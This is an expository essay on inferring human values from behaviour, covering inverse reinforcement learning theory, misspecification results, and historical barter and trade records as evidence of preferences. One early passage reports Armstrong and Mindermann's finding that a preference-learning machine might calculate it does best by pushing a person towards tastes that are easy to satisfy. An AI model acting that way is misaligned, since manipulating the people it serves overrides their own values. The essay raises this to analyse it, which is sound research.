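Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn and what the chosen policy earns, both measured by the person's true reward. Suppose a machine serves the man one drink, and the drink he wants is worth 1 while the other is worth −1. If it brings tea when he wanted coffee, the regret is 2, the maximum. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 whichever drink he wants, and no other policy guarantees less.

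Armstrong and Mindermann take their general result about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Behaviour alone rules out no reward functions, so watching people does not lower this bound.

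The theorem concerns the worst case, which includes very unusual people. A host who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that his guest secretly wants coffee can bring tea with an expected regret of two millionths. People reasonably act on such estimates all the time. But the estimate comes from the host, because nothing the guest has done supports one in a million over one in two.

The choice between explanations matters more when a machine can change how people behave. If advertisements persuade a woman to buy a drink she never wanted before, she may now want it and be buying it sensibly, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisements have overridden it. Both explanations fit every purchase she made before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may calculate that it does best by pushing her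 towards tastes that are easy to satisfy.

### Kasparov and the obvious move

Russell accepts the logic of Armstrong's argument but thinks it matters less than it seems. When the interviewer raised it in Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast episode about his book, he answered with the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion of the 1990s. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but reasoned so badly that he kept finding the best move. He would then have been miserable when he won, but expressed it as joy. Russell calls this an old idea in philosophy and credits it to Donald Davidson under the name "radical interpretation".

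Russell objects that it empties the word "preference" of meaning. If a chess player spends twenty moves reaching a position where he can checkmate in one, then resigns, and does the same every time he has an obvious win, nobody could sensibly say that he wants to win. Kasparov takes his obvious wins, so by the same standard he doesn't want to lose. This leads Russell to assume minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. He adds that people routinely infer each other's preferences reasonably well without assuming anything stronger.

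Armstrong agrees that people infer one another's values, but he argues that they can do so only because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which they did not learn from watching behaviour alone. He and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and minimal rationality is one of them. Russell said in the interview that the disagreement might be a matter of emphasis, which seems right.

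Armstrong expects the shared assumptions to work for ordinary people in familiar situations and to become unreliable elsewhere, including in a world that powerful AI has transformed. Programmers can also build these assumptions into a program without noticing. To make a clickbait filter, for example, they have to collect headlines that people will click on and wish they hadn't. The data records the clicks, but the programmers have to judge which ones people regret, and they may well think of this as debugging.

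Russell's argument about meaning also rules out only some explanations. It rules out the explanation that a man wants coffee but always takes tea, but not that he says "tea" out of habit. People often explain each other's choices by habit, and the word "preference" keeps its meaning when they do.

### When the choice is not obvious

To use minimal rationality, an observer has to recognise which choices are obvious. Kasparov's chess is close to the best case for the assumption. The observer can tell that a mate in one is obvious without knowing what Kasparov wants, because it takes only one step to see. The wish to win that the observer infers from such moves also lies behind moves that no observer would call obvious.

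The choice between a lump of coal and $1,000 needs no calculation either, but it is obvious mainly because the money is worth so much more to almost anyone. An observer who expects everyone to get it right for that reason has assumed something about their values before using the choice to infer them. If someone takes the coal, he has to decide whether she wanted it, perhaps because her grandfather dug it, or misunderstood the offer.

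With smaller stakes, the assumption gives a range. Suppose the shopper would plainly pay 10p more for a tin with less salt, but plainly not £10 more. The observer can conclude that the difference is worth between 10p and £10 to her, a hundredfold range that contains every price a shop might charge. At prices near the middle of that range, her decisions depend on the height of the shelf and the length of the queue as well as on her husband's blood pressure. To narrow the range, the observer has to know how often she errs when two options are close. That requires a model of her errors, which the assumption of minimal rationality was supposed to make unnecessary.

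Obvious choices can also contradict each other. Suppose a shopper decides at breakfast not to buy chocolate, then picks some up at the till that evening. Neither choice takes any calculation. If both reveal her preferences, she both wants the chocolate and doesn't want it, and minimal rationality gives no reason to trust one choice over the other.

The mislabelled soup is even harder to interpret. The choice is obvious to the shopper because she believes one tin has less salt, and both cost the same. An observer who knows the actual salt content but not her belief will conclude that she prefers more salt.

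### Looking for preferences inside the head

Armstrong's own way around the theorem is to look for preferences outside behaviour. An appendix to his paper with Mindermann uses a poker game to explain why that might work. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so they compare hands.

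A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he is about to. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet her call fits both. Someone who could inspect the procedure she followed could tell which she wanted. If it estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, she was after the money. But the inspector would have to be sure that a given step in the procedure estimates her chance of winning, and the steps in a human brain are not labeled by function.

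In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says that preferences lie in the small mental models people use when they consider a possibility and find it good or bad. For example, someone planning to see a film imagines going with and without a friend, and prefers going with the friend. Her preference would stay the same if almost anything else in the world were different. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, and he wants to collect many of a person's partial preferences and combine them into one utility function.

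He proposes default rules for combining a person's preferences. He adds together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, because few of them are exact opposites. He treats preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, as more fragile, and combines them so that none loses too much. A person's strong views about how to weigh her own preferences override these defaults.

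Armstrong worries less about contradictions between partial preferences than about gaps. Suppose an elected leader begins to rule like an autocrat. A voter may feel strongly that people should resist tyranny, and also that they should put up with governments they dislike until the next election. If she has never considered a case that is partly tyranny and partly a disliked elected government, she has no partial preference about it.

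The theorem still applies to the plan, and Armstrong doesn't claim otherwise. The plan replaces one normative assumption with another, that what a person pictures as better is what she prefers. This works for the mislabelled soup, because she pictures a dinner with less salt. But it is no improvement for the chocolate, because she pictures the bar as a good thing at the till and a bad thing at breakfast. It also requires evidence about what people are thinking, which a shop's records don't contain.

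### Unlimited data and computing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion, without proving a theorem, in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation, in any reasonable form, of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

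He argues that machine-learning systems normally improve by predicting their data more accurately, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes and so can never do better than she would. To do better, a machine needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy can't identify the right model of her errors, because any division of her behaviour into aims and errors that produces the same behaviour predicts equally well.

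Christiano doubts that anyone can write such a model down. Human decisions come from a tangle of evolved processes, and he thinks describing how they depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. He says that if the brain optimises anything, it is probably reproductive success, which is not the answer people are looking for. He also suspects that cognitive science might eventually show that the question of what people really want was badly posed.

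He allows an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is about right. Such a model can work for driving from one place to another, but he does not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

Inferring someone's values can go badly even when the task is narrow and the model is only slightly wrong. The machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. Their first observer assumed that she plans well apart from random slips, and tried to infer how much she cared about finishing. A good planner would start at once or not at all, so after six days of delay the observer was almost certain that she did not care. When she finished on the ninth day, the observer attributed the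 whole episode to random slips and ended up knowing little more than at the start.

A second observer allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and he never became confident that she didn't care. The first observer, whose model differed only in leaving out this ordinary human weakness, was confident of the wrong answer for most of the period.

More data does not necessarily reveal which model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The theory that she wants the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how she plans, it may get two or three days wrong and score worse. A program that keeps the better predictor will then select the theory that she enjoys boring tasks, and will predict that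 she keeps doing the task even after a shortcut to the goal appears.

### Which wrong models do no harm

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it would help to know which modelling mistakes an observer can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the most common models of choice, using two standards for the inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

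If an observer assumes that people choose perfectly, any mistake those people make can lead the observer to infer a reward under which the wrong choice looks best.

The Boltzmann choice rule allows for more kinds of mistakes. It meets the weaker standard if and only if, in every situation, the person chooses each option at least some of the time and the best one most often. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. This condition is similar to minimal rationality, except that it must hold for hard choices as well as easy ones. The buyer of "light" soup doesn't meet it, because she takes the wrong tin most often.

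The stronger standard is much harder to meet. The Boltzmann rule meets it only if the person actually follows that rule and the observer is wrong only about β. Suppose a shopper likes low-salt soup best, reduced-salt next and salty least, but takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because the reduced-salt tins are on the bottom shelf. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would correctly identify her favourite but rank salty soup second. A machine that shopped for her using this ranking would buy the wrong soup when the low-salt tins ran out. Similarly, the model in which people get a bonus for varying their choices tolerates an error only in the size of the bonus.

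All of these models fail if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, outside special cases such as a reward for only one kind of event. The impatient woman from the earlier example has a γ of 0.5, so she goes straight home for a reward of 3 instead of giving up 1 to fetch soup worth 5 one step later. An observer who knows everything except the value of the soup, and assumes a γ of 0.9, concludes that the soup is worth less than about 4.4. He would advise her not to pay 4.7 to have it delivered, even though it is worth 5 to her. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how general this result is, because researchers tend to choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

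They supposed in 2022 that a discount factor close to the right one would give a reward close to the right one. Testing this requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are. The numerical difference is unsuitable because doubling every reward can change the numbers a great deal without changing the order of any policies, while two sets of tiny rewards can be almost equal and order the policies in opposite ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure that first removes differences of scale and other differences that cannot affect the order. This measure is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike.

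They used this measure to derive the exact conditions under which a wrong model keeps the error below any chosen limit, and concluded that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors. The analysis is purely mathematical, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it does with real people. Inferring the wrong reward matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what a skilled driver cares about, but little to an engineer who wants a robot to copy the driving, since a reward that reproduces it will do.

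### The unused gym membership

The chocolate at the till is an example of a misspecification that psychologists have studied at length. Many experiments suggest that exponential discounting describes people less well than hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of

1/(1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a reward gains a great deal of pull when it is about to arrive.

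*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, also by Skalse and Abate, gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from the front desk:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has paid, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. She would now rather go home, even though her rewards have not changed and she has learned nothing new. Only exponential discounting guarantees that such reversals never happen.

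Her next choice depends on how she deals with her own changes of mind. If she doesn't foresee that she will stop wanting to exercise, she buys a gym membership and never uses it. If she does foresee it, she doesn't buy one. If she can hold herself to a plan, she buys one and exercises. The same reward therefore produces three different behaviours. An observer who assumes exponential discounting badly misreads at least one of them, because when she buys a membership and never exercises, he has to conclude that she likes buying memberships.

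Skalse and Abate prove that even if an observer knows a woman discounts hyperbolically, her behaviour generally does not contain enough information about her reward to identify the right optimal policy. This is partly because "optimal" has more than one meaning under such discounting. When she signs up for a gym, she thinks the best plan includes exercise, but once she has her membership card, she thinks it does not.

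### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer with the right model of error would see choices about only a tiny part of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. He is also sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin values health and that a scorpion threatens it.

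De Font-Reaulx argues that this works in general because people value most things for the sake of other things. An outcome's value is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the chances of other outcomes she values. Suppose Miriam puts the value of catching flu at −100 and of avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. If she has no feelings about the injection itself, being vaccinated is worth

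(−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.3) = 20

to her. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer can also reason backwards, and infer from her visit to the clinic that she wants to avoid flu. A program that stores only a reward for each outcome may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and will learn nothing about what she thinks of flu.

Unlike minimal rationality, this could let us infer a person's most basic values from a few obvious choices, then use the links to extend those values to choices that are not obvious and to events that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx is particularly hopeful about inferring attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has demonstrated an attitude to most of them, but they would destroy so much that people value that the attitude is easy to predict.

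However, the links cannot replace the obvious choices. In the formula, reversing the sign of everything Miriam values in itself reverses the value of everything else and leaves all the links intact. A person who longs for flu, and therefore dreads vaccination, has values as consistent as Miriam's. To rule out those reversed values, the observer has to assume that Miriam went to the clinic because she thought it would get her something she wanted. De Font-Reaulx makes that assumption openly. He says neuroscience strongly supports the idea that people compute expected value, but he does not try to derive it from behaviour, so his proposal is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

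The observer also needs to know what people believe, because their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. If he knows that the shopper takes "light" to mean low in salt, he can work out that she bought the soup for the sake of her husband's health. Otherwise he will conclude that she likes salt, and wrongly expect her to want crisps and bacon too.

Even when a person's beliefs are known, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should go by those beliefs or by accurate ones. Suppose a man asks a machine for a cigarette, and he smokes only because he wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health. The formula gives smoking a high value on his beliefs and a low value on accurate ones, so someone still has to decide which value the machine should act on.

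## Barter and trade records as evidence of preferences

De Font-Reaulx's method needs some actual choices to start from, and written records contain many. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that machines could read books to form a general expectation of what people care about, then refine it for each individual they deal with. His 2016 slides mention "vast amounts of evidence" about how people behave and what others think of it. An old barter record is about the plainest evidence of this kind, because it shows only that somebody gave up one thing to get another, with no plot or opinions.

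A trade record has some advantages over a novel as evidence of what people value. A man can exaggerate his love for his sheep in writing and lose nothing, but if he trades two of them away, he has two fewer. The parties to a sale four thousand years ago also didn't know that a machine would study it, so they can't have been trying to mislead one.

### Two sheep for sixty litres

Suppose a farmer offers 40 litres of barley for two sheep to a shepherd who has fifty. The shepherd refuses, then accepts an offer of 60. If he simply compared each offer with keeping the animals, the least he would have accepted is more than 40 litres and at most 60. The most the farmer would have given is at least 60 litres and could be much higher, since the shepherd never asked for more.

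When two men swap sheep for barley, the trade gives bounds on what each would accept, but the price is not the value of a sheep to either of them. If both had valued sheep and barley in the same proportion, neither would have gained by swapping.

The lower bound is also weaker than it looks, because people turn down acceptable offers when they expect better ones. A shepherd who guessed that the farmer would offer more might have refused 40 litres despite being willing to take 25 for the pair.

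Even good bounds apply only to these two sheep, given what each man already had. The shepherd might part with a lame ewe for 10 litres and want 40 for the next one, an average of 25. He might still refuse to sell the whole flock for 1,500 litres, because he would then have no livelihood and more barley than he could store. He might also refuse to give 30 litres to get a sheep back, since people often ask more for what they own than they would give to acquire it.

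An observer also needs to know why someone made a trade. A man who gives two sheep for 60 litres of barley may plan to exchange the barley for three sheep in a town two days' walk away, rather than eat it. In that case, the observer learns only that he thinks the extra sheep is worth the walk.

Or perhaps he owes a neighbour 60 litres of barley, due that evening, and will lose his ox if he doesn't pay. Forty litres would not save the ox, so he refuses 40 and accepts 60, as before. He might have given four sheep for the 60 litres. An observer who concludes that he will generally sell a sheep for 30 litres will be wrong, because the next morning, with the debt paid, he won't sell one for 50.

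Weevils may have spoiled a third of the grain without the shepherd noticing. If so, he accepted 40 litres of sound barley, the same amount he had refused a minute earlier. His two choices look contradictory until the observer knows what he believed was in the sack. The "light" soup example raised the same problem.

The seller's lowest price depends partly on what else he can do with the animals. In a drought, with no grass and no other buyer within reach, he may take 30 litres for a sheep he would have refused to sell for 60 in a good spring, even though his tastes haven't changed.

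Finally, the palace may have fixed the rate at 30 litres of barley a sheep. In that case, the seller would refuse 40 litres for two sheep because the offer is below the official rate, and his own lowest price could be 5 litres a sheep. The sale still shows that he preferred selling at the official rate to keeping the sheep, provided he was free to keep them. If he was a temple herdsman delivering animals and a scribe wrote down their equivalent in barley, the record doesn't reflect anyone's choice.

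Records of many sales at different prices would help more than a record of a single sale. Suppose the shepherds of a valley sell 100 sheep a week at 30 litres each. When a garrison arrives, buyers offer 35 litres and the shepherds sell 140 sheep a week. The lowest price the owners would accept was evidently between 30 and 35 litres for about 40 of those sheep. This inference works because the garrison changed the price without changing the shepherds' circumstances. If the price had risen because disease had killed half the flocks, the surviving sheep would also have been worth more to their owners, and the comparison would mean little. Even in the garrison example, the observer learns how the lowest acceptable prices vary across the valley but can't tell which shepherd would accept which price.

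### What nobody wrote down

A trade requires both wanting something and having something to give for it, so even complete trade records leave out some of what people want. A widow with nothing to exchange may want barley more than anyone else in the valley, but she makes no offer, so no scribe records one. A machine trained only on sales would learn about the wants of a farmer who buys two sheep for a feast, but not about hers.

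Refused offers usually go unrecorded, although they provide one of the two limits on any estimate of how much a person values something. An observer who has only the completed sales can see that people accepted 30 litres but not how many refused 25.

People don't trade everything they value. The shepherd would not sell his dog for any amount of barley, and nobody in the valley pays for water from the shared well. *Human Compatible* argues that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. The shepherd's attachment to his dog would affect a hypothetical choice, because he would refuse any offer. But his neighbours know that and never make one, so the dog has no price in the records, and a careless program could easily treat it as worthless.

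### Prices without haggling

The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey doubted that any economy had ever worked the way many economics textbooks describe early trade, with people like the shepherd and the farmer haggling freely without money or a going rate. "No example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described," she wrote in *Barter and Economic Disintegration* (1985). She had studied the Lhomi of north-eastern Nepal, who bartered a good deal but also knew about money. She argued that this kind of barter tends to appear when a monetary economy breaks down or when people are short of cash, and that there is no evidence that money grew out of barter.

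Humphrey did not deny that people barter, but her objection affects what a recorded swap is likely to mean. Most people who barter already have an idea of what things cost, and they often know each other and expect to deal again. A man may accept a poor price from his brother-in-law, or from a customer whose help he will need at harvest, and the entry for that sale looks like any other.

Historians of Mesopotamia, where most of the earliest records come from, raise a similar objection. Human Bridges' *Some Myths Regarding the Genesis of Enterprise* (2024) rejects the economist Carl Menger's account, in which bartering individuals gradually came to prefer silver and copper as means of payment. Hudson (2018), in *Palatial Credit*, describes schedules that gave each major commodity an equivalent in grain or silver, so that people could pay in anything on the list. He cites evidence that Babylonian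 accountants were using such equivalents by about 2600 BC. He also cites a review showing that the administrative ratio of barley to silver varied considerably among Sumerian cities. Because officials set these ratios, the variation is mainly evidence about those officials rather than about local tastes.

The best-known list of this kind opens the Laws of Eshnunna, a collection from a kingdom north-east of Babylon in about the eighteenth century BC. It sets one shekel of silver (a little over 8 grams) as the price of 300 litres of barley, 12 litres of ordinary oil, 600 litres of salt, or six minas (about 3 kilograms) of wool. Dividing one entry by another gives an exchange rate between any two goods. For example, a kilogram of wool is worth about 100 litres of barley, and a litre of oil is worth 25 litres of barley.

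Nobody knows for certain whether the prices listed at Eshnunna were actual prices, maximum prices, or prices that the king thought fair, which limits what a machine can infer from them about the relative values of goods in that society. The prices are all suspiciously round, and the list has a single price for barley, although barley is normally cheaper just after the harvest than just before it. Kings also liked to advertise low prices. Sin-kashid, who ruled Uruk some generations earlier, claimed in his inscriptions that a shekel bought 900 litres of barley in his reign, three times the amount at Eshnunna. An observer who took both figures at face value would conclude that people in Uruk valued barley much less than people in Eshnunna did.

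### The merchants of Assur

Merchants' own records reflect real decisions more closely. In the nineteenth century BC, traders from Assur, in what is now northern Iraq, carried tin and textiles by donkey to Anatolia and sold them for silver and gold. Archaeologists have found thousands of their letters, contracts and accounts at Kanesh, in central Turkey.

Barjamovic, Chaney, Coşar and colleagues (2019), in *Trade, Merchants, and the Lost Cities of the Bronze Age*, analysed about 12,000 of these tablets. They counted references to goods or merchants travelling from one city to another, and fitted a "gravity" model, in which trade between two cities grows with their sizes and shrinks with the distance between them:

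trade between i and j ∝ (size of i × size of j) / (distance)ᵏ

Historians know where some of the cities were, but not others. If a lost city traded heavily with one known city and hardly at all with another of the same size, it was probably nearer the first. The economists searched for the positions, sizes and rate of decline in trade with distance that best reproduced the counts in the trade records. Many of the positions agreed with those that historians had proposed from other evidence, and trade fell with distance at close to the modern rate.

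This is an impressive result from such old evidence, and it requires very few assumptions about what anyone wanted. The model assumes that merchants buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive. This holds whether the people of Anatolia liked Assyrian cloth for its warmth or its colour.

The same tablets would badly mislead an observer who inferred a merchant's tastes from his purchases. Klaas Veenhof found that a shekel of silver bought roughly 14 shekels of tin in Assur and roughly 7 in Anatolia, so a merchant who bought tin in Assur and sold it in Anatolia about doubled his silver, before paying for donkeys and taxes. He bought huge quantities of tin without wanting any of it for himself. His letters, which include instructions to agents about what to sell and what to do with the proceeds, are much better evidence of his aims than the quantities he bought.

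### Jam, carrots and cigarettes

The ideal way to learn about tastes from trade is to watch people who all start with the same goods, want them for their own use, and can't leave. The British economist R. A. Radford lived in such conditions as a prisoner during part of the Second World War. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945) describes camps in Italy and Germany, where each compound held 1,200 to 2,500 prisoners. They received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels, so differences in wealth caused very little of their trade.

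Trade among the prisoners began with simple swaps, such as a non-smoker giving a friend his cigarettes for chocolate. Within weeks they had rough scales of value, on which a tin of jam was worth half a pound of margarine plus something else, and a tin of diced carrots was worth almost nothing. Cigarettes then became the currency. In hot weather the prisoners wanted less cocoa and more soap. The price of oatmeal fell when it was no longer rare in the parcels.

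Radford also noticed that groups had different tastes. English prisoners, who mostly drank tea, sold coffee cheaply, while French prisoners in another part of the camp paid a great deal for it. One man who spoke Urdu made a living by buying tinned meat from Sikh prisoners and supplying them with butter and jam. As others took up this trade, prices in the Sikh and British parts of the camp moved closer together. An observer with only the later prices would have found hardly any sign that the two groups' tastes differed, and would have had to look at who was buying what.

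Prices for delayed payment can be misleading evidence about patience. A prisoner might advertise his treacle ration for four cigarettes now or five next week. If he was indifferent between the two, a cigarette a week away was worth 0.8 of a cigarette today. At the same rate, a cigarette a year away would be worth less than a hundred-thousandth of one today, which is implausible for a man saving his pay for after the war. He was more likely allowing for the chance that the buyer wouldn't pay, or that a new delivery would make cigarettes worth less. Prices rose a great deal when cigarettes arrived and fell again once the prisoners had smoked them, even though the prisoners liked treacle as much as before.

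Even good records of the camp's trades don't settle whether those trades show what people valued. Some heavy smokers sold so much of their food that they became malnourished, and the camp authorities for a time banned trade in the German rations because the malnourished smokers were a burden on the hospital's reserves. The smokers had traded voluntarily and repeatedly, with full knowledge of the prices. If every trade reveals a preference, they wanted cigarettes more than health. The ban doesn't prove that anyone thought they were mistaken about their own interests, because it was also intended to protect a shared stock of food.

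### Furs at Hudson Bay

Radford watched the trades himself, but historians of the fur trade have had to rely on accounts, and they have drawn opposite conclusions about what the traders wanted.

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English company founded in 1670, ran trading posts on the shores of Hudson Bay. Cree, Assiniboine and other Native traders came by canoe each summer to trade furs for guns, powder, kettles, cloth, tobacco and brandy. No coins changed hands. Company clerks priced everything in "made beaver", the value of one good beaver pelt, and every year they recorded the furs that came in and the goods that went out. These records cover decades, and the goods and the unit of account stay much the same throughout, which is very unusual for barter.

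E. E. Rich, the historian of the Hudson's Bay Company, argued in *Trade Habits and Economic Motivation among the Indians of North America* (1960) that Native hunters did not respond to prices as Europeans did. He argued that they came to the post for a more or less fixed set of supplies, so they would bring fewer pelts if the Company paid more for each one. Company men had said much the same to a parliamentary inquiry in 1749. They knew the trade at first hand, but they also had a motive to believe this, because critics were accusing the Company of stifling the trade by paying too little.

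An example with three imaginary hunters shows why this is hard to test. Each brings 60 pelts when a bundle of goods costs 6 pelts. The Company then raises what it pays for furs, so a bundle costs only 4.

| Hunter | Pelts before | Bundles before | Pelts after | Bundles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed list of needs | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Wants more goods and more free time | 60 | 10 | 52 | 13 |
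| Mostly wants more goods | 60 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

The first two hunters both bring fewer pelts when the price rises, so a fall in pelts does not show that a hunter's wants are fixed. The second hunter is better paid and chooses to work less. All three hunters also pass Afriat's test of consistency, because at the new price each could still have had whatever he chose at the old one. An observer has to look at the goods the first two hunters took home to tell them apart.

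Abraham Rotstein, an economist influenced by the historian Karl Polanyi, went further than Rich. He saw the trade as a kind of diplomacy, in which the parties fixed rates by agreement as part of an alliance. If he was right, the accounts reveal hardly anything about how much anyone wanted a kettle, for the same reason that the shepherd's sale at the palace rate reveals so little about sheep.

Arthur Ray and Donald Freeman tested this with the Company's accounts in *'Give Us Good Measure'* (1978), on the period before 1763. The directors in London set an official price for each good, but traders at the posts usually charged more, for instance by giving short measures of powder or cloth. Clerks recorded the gain as "overplus", which Ray and Freeman used to work out the terms people actually got. They found that these terms varied a good deal by place and over time. The Company's margin shrank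 where French traders competed for the same furs. The title comes from speeches in which Native trading leaders asked for full measures before they would begin trading.

This is strong evidence against rates fixed by alliance but weaker evidence against Rich's view, because a shopper with a fixed list also looks for the cheapest shop. Ray himself thought that people who moved camp often and travelled by canoe could use only so many goods. A family that declined a fourth kettle may have wanted it but not wanted to carry it.

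Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis used Hudson's Bay Company accounts to track what Native traders bought as the price of furs rose between 1716 and 1770. They published their findings in a 2001 article on York Factory, one of the Company's main posts, and in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010). As furs became more valuable, the traders bought more European goods and spent a smaller share on tools and household goods and a larger share on tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries. Carlos and Lewis concluded that Native traders responded to prices much as European consumers of the time did.

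Records of the Hudson Bay fur trade are better than most for inferring hunters' preferences. Fur prices rose largely because European hatters wanted more beaver and the French had pushed further inland. The hunters caused neither of these changes, so when they changed what they did, they were probably responding to the price rather than causing it.

Carlos and Lewis also explained why hunters did bring fewer pelts in some years. Using estimates of how fast beaver reproduce, they calculated that higher prices had led people to hunt more intensively, until the animals became scarce around some of the posts. A smaller catch could therefore be the delayed result of more effort. Someone who saw only the pelt counts might conclude that the hunters had everything they needed.

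The Company's letters also describe goods that people did not want. Thomas McCliesh, who ran York Factory, complained in 1728 that customers had berated him all summer about the quality of the powder, kettles and hatchets. The Company imported Brazilian tobacco through Lisbon because Native buyers preferred it to the alternatives. Buyers who accepted whatever met a basic need would not have put the Company to so much trouble. The account books alone would show rising sales of Brazilian tobacco but not the arguments that led the Company to stock it.

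The evidence favours Carlos and Lewis over Rich, at least on whether wants were fixed. It is weaker evidence of what any particular person wanted. The accounts give yearly totals for each post, so part of a rise in sales could come from more visitors. More visitors alone would not explain the shift towards luxuries, unless the new visitors had different tastes. Many of the Cree and Assiniboine traders were also middlemen, who used a gun or a kettle for a while and then sold it inland for more furs than they had paid. Their purchases partly reflect what people hundreds of miles away would pay, as an Assyrian's purchases of tin did. The accounts also omit furs and goods traded with the French, and the meat, fish and hides that people got for themselves and mostly lived on.

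Carlos and Lewis also had to choose a model of the buyer and, like Afriat, assumed a utility maximiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour have borrowed much the same assumption from economists, and disputes that preferences adequately represent what people value. The assumption seems reasonable for kettles and powder, since the buyers knew the goods well, complained about bad ones and had to live with a poor choice all winter.

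Brandy purchases are harder to interpret. The accounts show people buying more brandy as they grew richer, as they did with other luxuries, and Carlos and Lewis treat it as a luxury. Others might regard some of those purchases as lapses, as the woman in the supermarket regarded her chocolate. The accounts can't settle this, because the clerk recorded a gallon of brandy the same way whether or not the buyer later regretted it.

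## Experiments in which the setting changes the choice

The clerks at Hudson Bay could record only the trades that happened, under that year's conditions. An experimenter can offer the same goods again with one condition changed. Someone who ranks outcomes and picks the best one available should make the same choice both times, but people often don't.

### Mugs and chocolate

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989) describes an experiment in which the economist Jack Knetsch gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to exchange it for the mug. A second group of 87 students received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug. A third group of 55 chose between the mug and the chocolate.

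| Started with | Students | Went home with a mug | Went home with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

To switch, participants only had to hold up a piece of paper. If tastes in the three groups were similar, about 44% of the mug owners should have wanted the chocolate, but only 11% asked for it. So roughly a third of the mug owners kept a mug they would not have chosen if they had started with nothing. Nearly half of the chocolate owners likewise kept chocolate they would not have chosen.

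A completed trade is therefore better evidence of what someone prefers than a refusal. A student who keeps her mug may prefer it to chocolate, or may keep it only because she already has it. A student who trades it for chocolate has overcome whatever kept most of her classmates from trading, so she probably likes chocolate a good deal more. Similarly, if hardly anyone in a valley swaps sheep for barley, that doesn't show that everyone there already has what they want most.

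The experiment can't show how strong this pull is, because a student who finds the two goods almost equally attractive might keep her mug out of very slight inertia. Researchers need prices to measure the pull's strength.

### The price of a mug

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs to every second student in a class of 44 at Cornell and let the owners sell to the others. About half the mugs should have gone by chance to students who valued them less than their classmates did, and those students should have sold them.

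The class had first practised with tokens, whose only value was the cash that the experimenters promised to pay the holder. The amount differed from student to student. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicts. Over four rounds with mugs, they made only a fifth of the predicted number. The median owner asked more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and repetition did not close this gap.

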